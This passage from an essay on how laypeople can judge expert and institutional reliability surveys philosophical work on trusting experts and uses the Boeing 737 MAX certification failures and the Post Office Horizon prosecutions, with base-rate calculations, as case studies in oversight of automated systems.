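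David Coady, in *When experts disagree*, accepts that counting the experts on each side is often a bad way to decide, but he rejects Goldman's general principle that opinions which are not independent add nothing. In his view, Goldman's formal argument rests on an illegitimate assumption. A follower's opinion could be informative in at least one way. If an experienced statistician always defers to a particular colleague, her choice of whom to follow is evidence that he is good, and it should raise the applicant's estimate of his reliability above 0.8, even though she has never looked at the scoring system.

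### Credentials and interests

Degrees, professional licences and job titles are another form of agreement between experts. Goldman says that established members of a field certify newcomers who have mastered the methods and facts the certifiers consider fundamental. To use a credential, the applicant must know which institution granted it and whether that institution deserves its reputation. The applicant also can't tell from a credential that a whole field is mistaken, because the people who award it share the mistake. Goldman cites the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who argued that the expertise of mental health professionals was scientifically very doubtful despite the profession's emphasis on credentials.

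An expert's interests are often easier to discover. Goldman cites research by Friedberg and colleagues on published analyses of new cancer drugs. Of the analyses sponsored by non-profit organisations, 38 per cent reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies. The gap is large enough that knowing only who paid for an analysis helps a reader judge it. It does not prove that company money distorted the results, since companies may have chosen to pay for analyses of their more promising drugs.

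The applicant needs to know who paid each statistician, which may not be public. Even if she finds out, it may not help her choose between them, because one works for the lender and the other for a group that campaigns against lenders. Goldman worries more about bias across a whole research community, which is harder for outsiders to see. Researchers who compete for funding may all exaggerate how strong their evidence is, and their agreement would then look like confirmation.

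### Track record

Goldman thinks that past success may be the best evidence a layperson can get. She can check some of an expert's past answers without being an expert herself, because anyone can later judge some statements that only experts could judge when they were made. In 2000, few people could say whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will know. An astronomer whose predictions keep coming true must have some way of predicting eclipses that other people lack.

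A layperson can also check a repair without understanding how it was done. A car owner, for example, can see that the engine now starts. The expert's success is unlikely to be luck when there were thousands of possible answers to choose from, as there are when a doctor prescribes a medicine. Once a layperson has identified some experts this way, she can extend her trust to people they have trained or recommended.

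An expert's track record is useful to a non-expert only if she can find it and the outcomes are visible. Goldman notes that a juror can't investigate the witnesses. In credit scoring, some outcomes are also hidden. A lender can count the borrowers who defaulted, but not the applicants it turned away who would have repaid. An expert who vouched for the system could therefore build up a good record while missing these mistaken refusals.

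### Anderson's test for ordinary citizens

Goldman describes the layperson's situation as often daunting. But Elizabeth Anderson (2011) argues in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* that anyone with a high-school education and access to the web can judge whom to trust on a scientific question that affects public policy. She thinks democracy depends on this because citizens have to judge policies whose scientific basis they can't assess directly.

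Anderson asks about three qualities, including expertise and honesty. She ranks people's expertise in eight steps, from laypeople to the leaders of a field. A scientist from another field ranks low, although one with a relevant skill, such as a statistician judging the use of statistics, ranks somewhat higher. She gives much more weight to the testimony of people who regularly publish research in the field. To judge honesty, she looks for conflicts of interest, past fraud, selective use of data and persistent misrepresentation of opponents.

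The remaining quality Anderson names is epistemic responsibility, which means answering to other people who investigate the subject. Someone lacks it if he withholds data for no good reason, or announces results to the press before putting them to other experts. He also lacks it if he keeps repeating a publicly refuted claim without replying to the refutation, which Anderson calls dialogic irrationality. She imagines someone who denies evolution and says that no fossils show a transition between species. A palaeontologist describes a series of fossils leading from a four-legged land animal to modern whales, and the denier repeats that there are no such fossils. An observer who knows nothing about whales can see that he has not answered.

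After judging individual experts, the layperson should find out whether the trustworthy ones agree. If they do, Anderson advises accepting their view despite a few dissenters. If they don't yet agree, the layperson should suspend judgement. The evidence Anderson recommends includes reviews of published research, surveys of experts and reports from leading scientific bodies.

Anderson tries this out on climate change, using only what a simple Google search and a few prominent links turned up. The search led to Wikipedia, which described a 2004 review of published papers on climate science. Three-quarters of the papers endorsed or assumed the view that human activity was warming the planet, and none rejected it. The rest dealt with methods or the ancient climate and took no position.

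This shows that a non-expert could find the information in 2011 on a question that thousands of scientists had studied. The test might not work for a single lender's scoring system, because researchers outside the company may have published nothing about it, and then there would be no consensus to look up. The applicant could still use the criteria for honesty and responsibility, for example by asking whether the lender had let anyone independent see its data.

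### Whether people use such criteria fairly

Anderson distinguishes between being able to judge experts and being disposed to do so. She thinks many Americans are not disposed to, and blames irresponsible media, social networks divided by party, and a tendency to distrust experts whose findings conflict with one's cultural values.

Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and Braman (2011) tested this last tendency on 1,500 American adults in *Cultural Cognition of Scientific Consensus*. They asked participants to imagine that a friend planned to read a book on a disputed subject and wanted to know whether its author seemed a knowledgeable and trustworthy expert. The researchers invented scientists as the authors, gave them excellent credentials, including posts at leading universities, and varied the position each one took.

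When the scientist described climate change as an established risk, participants with individualistic values were over 70 percentage points less likely than those with egalitarian values to consider him an expert. When he said that the evidence was unsettled, the egalitarians were over 50 points less likely than the individualists to consider him one. His credentials were the same in both versions, so participants seem to have judged his expertise partly by whether they liked his conclusion, which is the reverse of what Goldman and Anderson recommend.

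The topics in this experiment were politically charged, and people may judge experts on credit models or accounting software more impartially. But someone who has been refused a loan has a strong reason to prefer one answer, and she may find the consumer group's statistician more convincing than she would if she had no stake.

### Fields that offer outsiders no test

Anderson's criteria rely on a field to rank its own members through publications, citations and prizes, which is reasonable if the field as a whole is sound. In *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, C. Thi Nguyen asks how an outsider could know whether a field is sound. He does not discuss Anderson's paper, but his answer limits where her criteria work.

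Nguyen calls a field obvious if outsiders can recognise success in it. He can barely understand what an aeronautical engineer says about aircraft, but he knows that planes rarely crash. This gives him reason to trust the discipline as a whole, and therefore its licences and peer review. In subtle fields, it takes expertise to tell good work from bad. Nguyen says he could not distinguish a good proof in number theory from mechanically generated garbage.

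An outsider can sometimes check a subtle field through its connection to an obvious one. Few people can assess particle physics, but nuclear engineers rely on it, and anyone can see that reactors work. Nguyen calls a subtle field with no such connection a cognitive island. He thinks the most likely examples are morality and the appreciation of art. He suggests that high finance before the mortgage crash was nearly one, because outsiders found it very hard to check.

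Nguyen argues that expert advice can be useful even on a "cognitive island", a subject in which only experts can identify other experts. Some philosophers have concluded that it is useless there, because anyone who could identify the experts would not need their advice. Nguyen replies that most people who want moral advice already have some moral understanding. They may recognise that a friend often notices things they missed, or gives arguments that they later find better than their own. But they still use their own judgement to choose advisers, and if it is badly wrong, they will choose bad advisers who reinforce their errors. Nguyen calls this a runaway echo chamber, and it can happen to people who are neither lazy nor dishonest.

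People with different values will choose different experts, so they can't settle a dispute by turning to an expert they all accept. The law can determine who has the final say, but this doesn't give the losing side a reason to think the decision is correct.

A credit model raises questions of both accuracy and fairness. It is fairly easy to test whether its predictions match what borrowers did, at least for people who received loans. But whether it is fair to count someone's occupation against her is partly a moral question, and a regulator with an excellent record of checking accuracy may have no special authority on it. When a regulator declares a model "fair", a layperson should find out whether it tested the model's accuracy or judged the moral question.

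### What changes when the expert is an institution

Goldman and Anderson write mainly about individual experts, but under the reliance argument people would rely on bodies that check automated decisions. An institution can give outsiders evidence that a lone expert usually can't.

If a regulator publishes its reasons, a reader can apply Anderson's test for dialogic irrationality by checking whether the regulator answered the main objections from each side. She doesn't need to attend a hearing or understand every technical point. The rules on who funds the regulator, who appoints its members and what financial interests they may hold are often public too. These rules are easier to check than an individual's motives, but they can't guarantee that nobody pressured the staff.

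A layperson can use Goldman's argument about numbers to judge how much weight to give the second opinion that an appeal provides. An appeal body that hears new evidence and commissions its own test might well catch the regulator's mistake, so its agreement should raise a layperson's confidence. If it considers only whether the regulator followed the correct procedure, it would probably uphold a careful but mistaken finding as readily as a correct one, so its agreement adds little on the technical question. A regulator that rarely loses on appeal may therefore be very accurate, or may face an appeal body that seldom examines its findings closely.

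Institutions also have longer track records than individuals, but the staff and budget behind an old success may be gone, and the task may have changed. Supervising banks' reserves well for decades does not show that a financial regulator can test a machine-learning model.

Often the only evidence about a system is that a regulator has never criticised it. Nguyen, drawing on the philosopher Sanford Goldberg, explains when such silence is informative. People who heard nothing about a meteor hitting a major city yesterday can be confident that none did, because many others would have noticed and spoken up. A regulator's silence about a lender is reassuring only if the regulator has examined the lender and would have published what it found. If no complaint or scheduled audit led the regulator to look, its silence isn't evidence either way.

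People can easily misjudge an institution by how it presents itself. In *Lateral Reading and the Nature of Expertise*, Wineburg and McGrew (2019) watched 10 historians with doctorates, 10 professional fact-checkers and 25 Stanford undergraduates assess websites. One task was to compare the sites of two American medical organisations. The American Academy of Pediatrics is the main professional body for children's doctors, while the American College of Pediatricians is a small group that broke away from it over adoption by same-sex couples. All the fact-checkers judged the Academy's site more reliable, but only half the historians and a fifth of the students did.

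The historians and students tended to stay on a site and study it closely, and official-looking logos and names often misled them. The fact-checkers soon left the site to see what other sources said about the organisation, and they reached better conclusions in a fraction of the time. With so few participants, the exact percentages could easily have been different, and professional fact-checkers are not typical readers. But they did not need to know more medicine than the others to do the task, because their advantage was in finding out who was behind a source.

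Judging whether to rely on an expert takes much less skill than testing a credit model, and the same skill applies to many subjects. A loan applicant who relies on a regulator doesn't need to know statistics, but she does need to find out whether the regulator examined the system, who paid for the work, and whether anyone independent could have caught a mistake. If the regulator publishes none of this, being careful won't help her decide whether to rely on it.

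## Aircraft certification and the Boeing 737 MAX

Commercial aviation is probably the best evidence for the reliance argument. Hardly any passengers can judge whether an aircraft's design is safe, so they rely on the authorities that approve the aircraft, the airline and the crew. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, reported 51 accidents among 38.7 million flights in 2025, or 1.32 per million. Eight were fatal, killing 394 people on board.

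The overall accident rate has hardly changed recently. IATA puts the average for the past ten years at 1.31 per million flights. But fatal accidents fell from one per 3.5 million flights in 2012–2016 to one per 5.6 million in 2021–2025, according to AviationPros' *IATA Safety Report Highlights Airport Infrastructure And Ground Handling Risks*. The fatal accident rate varies a lot from year to year because there are so few of these accidents, with only one in 2023.

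Arnold Barnett, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and his former student Jan Reig Torra estimate how likely a passenger is to die each time he or she boards a flight. Fortune (2025) and MIT News report their worldwide figures:

| Period | Passenger boardings per death |
|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 350,000 |
| 1978–1987 | 750,000 |
| 1988–1997 | 1.3 million |
| 1998–2007 | 2.7 million |
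| 2008–2017 | 7.9 million |
| 2018–2022 | 13.7 million |

The risk of dying in a plane crash has roughly halved every decade, and is now about 39 times lower than in the first period. At the latest rate, someone who took one flight a day would fly for about 37,500 years on average before dying in a crash.

This is due partly to regulators, but also to better engines, navigation and weather forecasting, and to airlines' commercial reasons to avoid crashes. The figures show that passengers are right to trust the system as a whole, but they don't show how much each part contributes to safety.

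### Certification, reporting and investigation

Before airlines can fly a new aircraft model, its manufacturer needs a type certificate from an aviation authority, which in the United States is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The manufacturer must use analysis and tests to show that the design meets the safety rules. A manufacturer updating an older model can apply for an amended certificate, and the authority then concentrates on the changes and what they affect. Each finished aircraft also needs its own certificate of airworthiness.

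Once the aircraft is in service, manufacturers and airlines must report certain kinds of failure. If the reports reveal a dangerous fault, the FAA can issue an airworthiness directive, which legally requires airlines to inspect the aircraft, repair it or change how they fly it.

When an aircraft crashes, international rules call for an investigation to prevent further accidents, not to assign blame. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board does this work. The board is separate from the FAA and often criticises it, but can only make recommendations. IATA, the airlines' association, is concerned about widespread delays in completing investigations, according to AVweb's *IATA Reports Lower Accident Rate, Higher Fatalities In 2025*.

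Aviation has a strong trigger for review because a crash is impossible to miss and normally leads to an investigation. Nobody investigates a wrongly refused loan in this way. But the investigation comes only after people have died, so passengers on a new aircraft model depend mainly on certification.

### How MCAS worked

The Boeing 737 MAX was an update of an aircraft that the FAA first certified in 1967. Under pressure to compete with a new Airbus model, Boeing gave the MAX larger engines and placed them differently from those on the previous 737. The new engines made the aircraft less stable in some conditions, so Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots.

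MCAS relied on a sensor that measured the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If this angle becomes too large, the wing loses lift and the aircraft stalls. When the reading was too high, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to lower the nose. If the pilots raised the nose again and the reading was still too high, MCAS could lower it again.

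The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS relied on just one. A single faulty sensor could therefore make the software push the nose down when nothing else was wrong. An alert was supposed to warn pilots when the two sensors disagreed, but it was inoperative on more than 80 per cent of the aircraft. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), Boeing knew this by August 2017 and planned to delay the fix until 2020.

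Boeing originally designed MCAS for steep turns at high speed. In March 2016, two senior managers approved a redesign that let it move the stabiliser further at low speed. Boeing did not repeat its analysis of what would happen if the system failed. One of the managers, the MAX's chief project engineer, later told the committee that he had not known that MCAS relied on one sensor or that it could activate repeatedly.

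Within hours of that approval, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove all mention of MCAS from the pilots' operations manual. The FAA officials who granted the request did not know about the redesign. The committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the two steps.

Boeing had a financial reason to play down the new software. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training for pilots moving from the previous 737 model. Southwest had ordered 200 aircraft, so such a requirement would have cost Boeing at least $200 million on that contract alone.

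Boeing also had evidence that pilots might not respond quickly enough. In a 2012 simulator test, one of its test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and described the result as "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumes that pilots will respond to this sort of fault within four seconds. Boeing recorded the test in at least six internal documents, but the committee found no evidence that it told the FAA or its customers.

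### The two crashes

On 28 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX flew from Denpasar to Jakarta with a newly installed sensor that gave false readings. MCAS pushed the nose down while the pilots struggled to hold it up. A third pilot travelling in the cockpit told them to switch off electrical power to the stabiliser. They landed safely, but the captain did not write in the maintenance log that they had switched off the power.

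The next day, a different crew flew the same aircraft out of Jakarta. MCAS activated more than 20 times, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, another false sensor reading set off MCAS four times on an Ethiopian Airlines flight from Addis Ababa. That aircraft crashed after six minutes, killing 157 people and bringing the death toll from the two crashes to 346.

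Both airlines faced allegations of poor maintenance, and some people blamed the pilots, but each captain had flown Boeing 737s for more than 5,000 hours. Aircraft designers also have to expect that sensors will sometimes fail and that pilots will sometimes be slow to understand why. The usual safeguard is a second source of information. The aircraft carried a second sensor, but MCAS did not use it.

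### What Boeing's employees did for the FAA

American law allows the FAA to delegate certification work to qualified people outside the agency. At Boeing, authorized employees examined designs and test results and decided, on the FAA's behalf, whether the designs complied with its rules. Boeing still paid these employees. An FAA office supervised them and kept some decisions for itself.

After the second crash, the FAA asked a team of specialists from its own staff, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities to examine how the flight controls had been certified. The team, called the Joint Authorities Technical Review, found in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) that the FAA had delegated a high percentage of approvals on the MAX. The supervising office had too few specialists, and some of its engineers had limited knowledge of key technical aspects of the aircraft. The FAA therefore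 knew too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's plans for certifying it were adequate.

Boeing's documents made it harder for the FAA to check MCAS. None of the documents Boeing submitted evaluated MCAS as one complete function, and the company did not consistently update its safety assessments when the design changed. At a meeting in 2013, Boeing employees agreed to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might lead to more certification work and training. One of the Boeing employees acting for the FAA approved of this plan.

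A later investigation by the Transportation Department's Inspector General found that FAA flight-test staff knew about the redesign, but key certification engineers and the people who decided on pilot training did not (American Machinist, *US Investigator Raps Boeing and FAA for 737 MAX Certification*). The FAA first reviewed MCAS in detail in January 2019, nearly two years after it had certified the aircraft.

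Some of Boeing's representatives noticed the danger. In 2015, one asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. After a test flight in June 2016, one raised concerns about faulty readings and MCAS working against the pilot. Colleagues dismissed these concerns, and the committee found that the representative did not pass them on to the FAA. At least four representatives also knew of the 10-second simulator result and did not report it.

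Their position may help explain this silence. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 per cent of the representatives who replied said they perceived "undue pressure", and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it. The survey can't show whether fear kept anyone quiet about MCAS. Boeing also argued that the rules did not require it to share the simulator result, so a representative may have said nothing for that reason instead.

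There was also pressure inside the FAA. The committee describes cases in which FAA managers overruled their own technical experts and sided with Boeing, including one about lightning protection on the 787. In a draft survey of the agency's safety staff, 43 per cent of respondents thought the FAA delegated too much, and 49 per cent believed it would not address safety concerns.

The committee's Democratic staff wrote its report, which is harsh about both Boeing and the FAA. In a statement published by AJOT, two senior Republicans on the committee said that the FAA had followed its certification process but had relied on assumptions that it needed to re-examine. Boeing and the FAA also maintained that the aircraft had complied with the regulations. This is a weak defence, because it means that an aircraft could pass every required check and still have a fatal flaw. The international team similarly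 warned that, as systems grow more complex, an aircraft that complies with every rule is not necessarily safe.

Foreign authorities had largely relied on the FAA's certification when they approved the MAX in 2017, so their approvals added little independent evidence that it was safe. They acted more independently after the second crash, when China, the European Union and Canada all grounded the aircraft before the FAA did on 13 March 2019.

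### The FAA's estimate of the risk

The FAA had a chance to ground the MAX after the first crash. In December 2018, its engineers estimated what would happen if nobody fixed MCAS. They assumed a fleet of 4,800 aircraft with a 30-year life, and that one pilot in 100 would fail to respond properly when MCAS activated wrongly. On that basis, they predicted more than 15 fatal crashes, or about one every two years, and over 2,900 deaths.

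The FAA was deciding about a much shorter period, however. It expected Boeing to have a fix by July 2019, and fewer than 400 of the aircraft were in service. A rough calculation, which is not the FAA's own, shows how much difference this makes. If 4,800 aircraft each fly for 30 years, they fly for 144,000 aircraft-years in total, so 15 crashes would be one per 9,600 aircraft-years. Four hundred aircraft flying for seven months make about 233 aircraft-years. The expected number of crashes before the fix would then be:

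233 / 9,600 ≈ 0.024

This is about one chance in 40, and officials who believed that figure might have thought they could wait. But the result depends heavily on the assumption about pilots. If half of them failed to respond properly, instead of one in 100, the expected number of crashes before the fix would be 50 times higher, or about 1.2.

There were already reasons to doubt the assumption. Investigators knew of two flights on which a false reading had set off MCAS. One had crashed, and the crew of the other had needed a third pilot's help. Two flights are too few to give a reliable failure rate, and these were an unrepresentative sample because the crash drew attention to both. Other crews might have handled the same fault without anyone recording it. But the simulator result was further evidence that even an expert could be too slow, and Boeing had not shared it.

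The FAA also thought it had already reduced the danger. Nine days after the Lion Air crash, it issued an emergency directive reminding pilots how to deal with a stabiliser that moves by itself. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, told the committee that pilots were part of the system and that the FAA relied on them to do certain things. In February 2019, he and his colleagues described the first crash to two congressmen as a "one-off". Meanwhile, Boeing delivered nearly 150 more aircraft.

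The directive did not prevent the Ethiopian Airlines crash. According to the investigators' preliminary report, the crew did switch off power to the stabiliser, but could not move it by hand and appear to have switched the power back on.

It isn't clear how far up the FAA the estimate went. A review board in its Seattle office saw it, but Bahrami said he was not familiar with the details, and the agency refused to tell the committee who else knew. According to HSToday, the Inspector General later recommended that the FAA document how it makes decisions such as whether to ground a fleet, and that it revise its handbook for estimating risk. AVweb's *DOT’s Third FAA Review Suggests ‘Lessons Learned’ From 737 Max* adds that, after the second crash, the FAA waited for better data and did not overrule an internal recommendation to ground the aircraft.

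### What changed afterwards

The FAA grounded the MAX for 20 months. FAA (2022) lists the faults it reviewed before lifting the ban, including MCAS's reliance on one sensor, its repeated activation and its power over the stabiliser. The revised software compares both sensors and pushes the nose down only once each time they show a high angle. Pilots must now train for an MCAS failure in a simulator.

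The Senate Commerce Committee found that even in this review, Boeing had inappropriately influenced FAA simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure. The tests concerned the same assumption about reaction time that had misled the FAA in 2018.

The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which Congress passed in December 2020, requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about any system that can move the flight controls without direct input from the pilot. The FAA must approve the manufacturers' employees who act on the FAA's behalf, and their managers must not interfere with that work. Before it delegates decisions about a critical design feature, the FAA must check the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will respond.

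These changes directly address what went wrong on the MAX, but putting them into practice took longer. Gates (2021) reported in February of that year that the Inspector General thought the FAA had still not done enough to ensure proper oversight of the most critical systems. Three years later, an expert panel set up under the Act found that Boeing had reorganised how it managed its representatives, which made retaliation against them less likely, but that the company could still retaliate through decisions about pay and layoffs.

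The criminal case against Boeing ended without a trial. In January 2021, prosecutors charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the United States by misleading the FAA about MCAS, but agreed to drop the charge if the company met certain conditions. Boeing agreed to pay $2.5 billion, including $500 million for the victims' families, with most of the rest for airlines. In 2024, the Justice Department decided that Boeing had broken the agreement, and the company agreed to plead guilty, but a judge rejected the terms of the plea. The department then agreed not to prosecute, and the judge dismissed the case in November 2025. The only person tried, a former Boeing chief technical pilot, was acquitted in 2022.

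The victims' families received money, but no court tested the evidence against Boeing. The more important remedy for other passengers was the repair of the aircraft, which the FAA required without waiting for the criminal case.

The FAA has continued to delegate certification work to Boeing. In January 2024, a panel blew out of a nearly new MAX in flight because workers had not put back the bolts that held it in place. The failure was in manufacturing, not design, but it led the FAA to limit production and send more inspectors to Boeing's factories. In 2025, the FAA nonetheless renewed Boeing's authority to act on its behalf for another three years. That September, it let Boeing resume issuing some airworthiness certificates for finished 737 MAX and 787 aircraft, a task the FAA had taken over for the MAX in 2019. Boeing and the FAA were to issue the certificates in alternate weeks.

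### Whether the maker's expertise justifies delegation

Supporters of delegation argue that an aircraft's builders know it best. A regulator that did everything itself would need far more staff and might still understand the design less well. In 2019, the FAA's acting head told senators that ending delegation would require about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. AI developers that test their own models can make a similar argument about expertise.

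The long-term safety figures give this defence some support. Most aviation authorities delegate work, and the FAA did so for much of the period when flying became much safer. The international team criticised the FAA's supervision of Boeing, but thought that even extensive delegation need not compromise safety if the regulator is sufficiently involved.

Boeing's employees on the MAX had enough expertise to ask about the single sensor and to recognise a catastrophic simulator result. But they were not independent, because they worked for the company whose design they were judging, and the FAA did not receive what they knew. Delegation can supply a regulator with competence, but it may weaken independence and the regulator's access to information.

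The maker also does not always know the system as well as the defence assumes. Boeing's knowledge of MCAS was spread across many people, and the chief project engineer approved the redesign without knowing some of the most important facts about it. An outside examiner who knew less than Boeing's specialists might still have exposed this gap by asking for a complete description of the system.

A regulator can therefore delegate much of the testing, but it needs enough specialists of its own to choose what to examine closely and to repeat some of the work. The FAA can do this for finished aircraft by alternating weeks of inspection with Boeing. If its inspectors regularly found more faults in their weeks than Boeing's staff did in theirs, the agency would have a warning before anyone was hurt. It can't make this comparison for a new design, which it certifies only once, so its own specialists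 have to examine features such as MCAS.

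## The Post Office Horizon cases in Britain

The Post Office, a state-owned British company, ran its branches on an accounting system called Horizon, and for years it treated Horizon's figures as proof that money was missing. When a branch's accounts came out short, investigators usually suspected theft rather than a fault in the system. The Independent's *The Post Office scandal in numbers*, which draws on the public inquiry's first report, says that courts convicted about 1,000 people between 1999 and 2015. City AM's *Post Office and Fujitsu chiefs ‘maintained fiction’ on faulty Horizon system* gives about 1,000 prosecutions, with 50 to 60 of the accused escaping conviction. Some 236 people went to prison.

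The Post Office brought most of these prosecutions itself, as any private party in England and Wales may do, so it was both the supposed victim and the prosecutor. But the accused still went before independent criminal courts, and at least one jury heard two experts discuss whether Horizon worked. In 2019 a civil court found that Horizon had repeatedly caused errors in branch accounts.

### How a software fault became a debt

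Most Post Office branches belong to sub-postmasters, self-employed people who run them under contract, often alongside a shop. In *Judgment (No.6) “Horizon Issues”*, Mr Justice Fraser (2019) describes Horizon, the computer system they had to use. It recorded sales of stamps, payments of bills and benefits, and transactions for banks and hundreds of other clients. The technology company Fujitsu ran it for the Post Office.

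Every four or five weeks, the sub-postmaster had to balance the accounts. Horizon took the cash and stock in the branch at the start of the period, applied every transaction it had recorded since, and worked out what should be there at the end. The sub-postmaster counted what was actually there and entered the figures. For cash:

shortfall = cash Horizon expects − cash in the branch

A shortfall can mean that cash is missing or that Horizon has overstated how much the branch should hold. Suppose a branch starts with £10,000, receives a delivery of £2,000, takes in £30,000 from customers and pays out £25,000. It should hold £17,000. If Horizon records the delivery twice, it will show that the branch should hold £19,000, and the sub-postmaster will seem to have lost £2,000 even though no cash is missing.

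Something very similar happened in 2015 at Dalmellington in Scotland. A sub-postmistress tried to transfer £8,000 to an outreach branch, a small site that a main branch serves. Horizon recorded the transfer four times, so she appeared to be £24,000 short. This fault had probably been in the system since 2010.

A sub-postmaster could print a list of transactions on a long paper till roll, but only for the previous 42 days, or 60 in later years. The list showed what Horizon had recorded, so it didn't help someone who suspected that the record was wrong. The only record of the keys pressed in the branch was in audit data that Fujitsu held and charged the Post Office to retrieve. In Fraser's court, the experts for both sides agreed that sub-postmasters could not trace the causes of some shortfalls on their own. The Post Office could not trace them without Fujitsu either.

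Sub-postmasters also could not record a disagreement in Horizon. It had no button for disputing a figure, and a Fujitsu witness said this was deliberate. They could ring a helpline, but the call had no effect in Horizon. They had to make good a shortfall of less than £150 at once, but could ask for time to pay a larger one. They could not trade in the next period until they had completed the statement for the current one. Some who could not pay declared cash they did not have so they could open the next morning. This exposed them to a charge of false accounting, whatever had caused the shortfall.

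### The presumption that a computer works

Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required prosecutors in England and Wales who relied on a computer record to show that the computer had been operating properly, or that any malfunction had not affected the record's accuracy. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, recommended repealing section 69. Parliament agreed, and the repeal took effect in April 2000, while the Post Office was installing Horizon across the country.

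The courts then returned to an older rule for mechanical instruments such as clocks and speed meters. Under this rule, they presume that a machine was working properly unless there is evidence to the contrary. In principle the prosecution still has to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, but it has to prove that the machine was reliable only if the defendant first produces enough evidence of a fault to raise the issue. Sub-postmasters had almost no such evidence.

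The Law Commission supported repeal partly because evidence often passed through several computers, and nobody could vouch for all of them. It also accepted the legal scholar Colin Tapper's view that most computer errors are either immediately detectable or caused by mistakes in the data entered. The Dalmellington fault was an exception that went undetected for years, and when it produced a wrong figure, the user was the obvious suspect.

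Keeping section 69 might not have saved many sub-postmasters, however. In 1993 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, allowed a store detective to vouch for a shop's tills because she knew how they worked. Prosecutors could have asked a Fujitsu employee to vouch for Horizon. Even after the repeal, Fujitsu staff kept using wording close to section 69 in their witness statements, assuring courts that the system had been working properly.

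### Seema Misra's trial

Seema Misra took over the post office in West Byfleet, Surrey, in 2005. Shortfalls soon appeared, and by early 2008 they had reached about £74,000. She admitted false accounting because she had signed off figures she knew were wrong, but she denied theft. Her trial at Guildford Crown Court in October 2010 was one of the few in which the defence used its own expert to challenge Horizon.

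The defence expert, Charles McLachlan, had transaction records for only part of the period and did not have Fujitsu's full records of known faults. He could suggest ways Horizon might have gone wrong, but he could not show that any of them had happened in West Byfleet. The prosecution's expert, Gareth Jenkins, was a Fujitsu engineer who had worked on Horizon for years. Jenkins told the jury about one known fault, named after the Callendar Square branch in Falkirk, and said he had found no sign of it in Misra's records. The defence asked judges more than once to stop the case because of inadequate disclosure, but they refused.

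The prosecutor conceded that Horizon was not perfect, but argued that Misra would have noticed a computer problem. In his summing-up, the judge reminded the jury that nobody had seen Misra take money and that there was no evidence that she had hoarded or spent it. He then asked whether they accepted that Horizon was a tried and tested system, in use at thousands of post offices. The jury convicted Misra, who was pregnant when the judge sentenced her to 15 months in prison.

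Less than two weeks before the trial, Jenkins wrote a Fujitsu note describing another fault, which could make a branch's accounts appear to balance when they did not. The jury did not hear about it. The fault affected the new online version of Horizon, which arrived after Misra had left her branch, so it could not explain her shortfalls. But it would have been useful to her defence, which was trying to show that Horizon could produce wrong accounts without the user noticing.

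In 2013 Simon Clarke, a barrister advising the Post Office, concluded that Jenkins had failed to tell courts about faults he knew of and had breached his duty as an expert witness. Jenkins later told the public inquiry that he had not understood what those duties were. The Post Office did not give Clarke's advice to people it had convicted until 2020.

The presumption affected this verdict less than people sometimes suggest, because the jury heard evidence for and against Horizon and did not have to take its reliability for granted. Misra's main difficulty was that Fujitsu held the evidence against Horizon and her defence lacked access to it. The only person in court who knew the system well was a Fujitsu employee on the prosecution's side.

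### What a low error rate proves

Horizon may well have been right nearly all the time, as a jury might reasonably expect of a system used in thousands of branches. But that overall accuracy is much weaker evidence about a particular defendant than it seems.

Suppose that 12,000 branches file accounts every month, and that software puts a false shortfall into one set of accounts in 1,000. The branches file 144,000 accounts a year, so 144 of them will contain a false shortfall. Suppose also that 100 sub-postmasters a year really steal, and that each theft shows up as one shortfall. The software's share of all shortfalls is then:

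144 / (144 + 100) ≈ 59 per cent

Although the system is right 99.9 per cent of the time, a sub-postmaster whose accounts show a shortfall is more likely than not to be innocent. The prosecutor's fallacy is to confuse the chance that an innocent person's accounts will show a shortfall, which is one in 1,000, with the chance that a person whose accounts show a shortfall is innocent.

The answer depends on how often the software fails, as these figures for the same invented network show:

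| Accounts with a false shortfall | False shortfalls a year | Software's share of all shortfalls |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 144 | 59% |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 14 | 13% |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 1 | 1% |

Even at one in 10,000, a court that convicted everyone with a shortfall would convict one innocent person for roughly every seven thieves. To tell which row applied, a court would need to know how many faults Horizon had and how many branches they affected.

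A failed search for the missing money also changes the calculation. Suppose investigators would find some trace of the money in half of all real thefts. If they find none, only 50 of the 100 thefts remain as possible explanations, and the software's share in the first row rises from 59 to 74 per cent. The lack of any trace of the money in Misra's case should therefore have counted in her favour. Honest mistakes at the counter also cause real shortfalls. Including them in this example would make theft an even less likely explanation.

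Many defendants had shortfalls month after month, which a software fault could explain. A branch that often does the kind of transaction that triggers a fault, or that has a poor connection, may be affected repeatedly while its neighbours have no trouble. If false shortfalls affected one account in 1,000 at random each month, the chance of three in a row would be one in a billion, but software faults don't occur at random. In 2006 a Fujitsu support engineer wrote of one Horizon problem that it had "been around for years" and affected a number of sites most weeks.

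### Who kept the matter alive

No regulator was responsible for checking Horizon, but the Post Office's auditors, Ernst & Young, noticed part of the problem. Fraser records that in 2011 they reported that there were too few controls on powerful forms of access to the system. Nobody corrected these weaknesses promptly, and sub-postmasters on trial did not learn of them.

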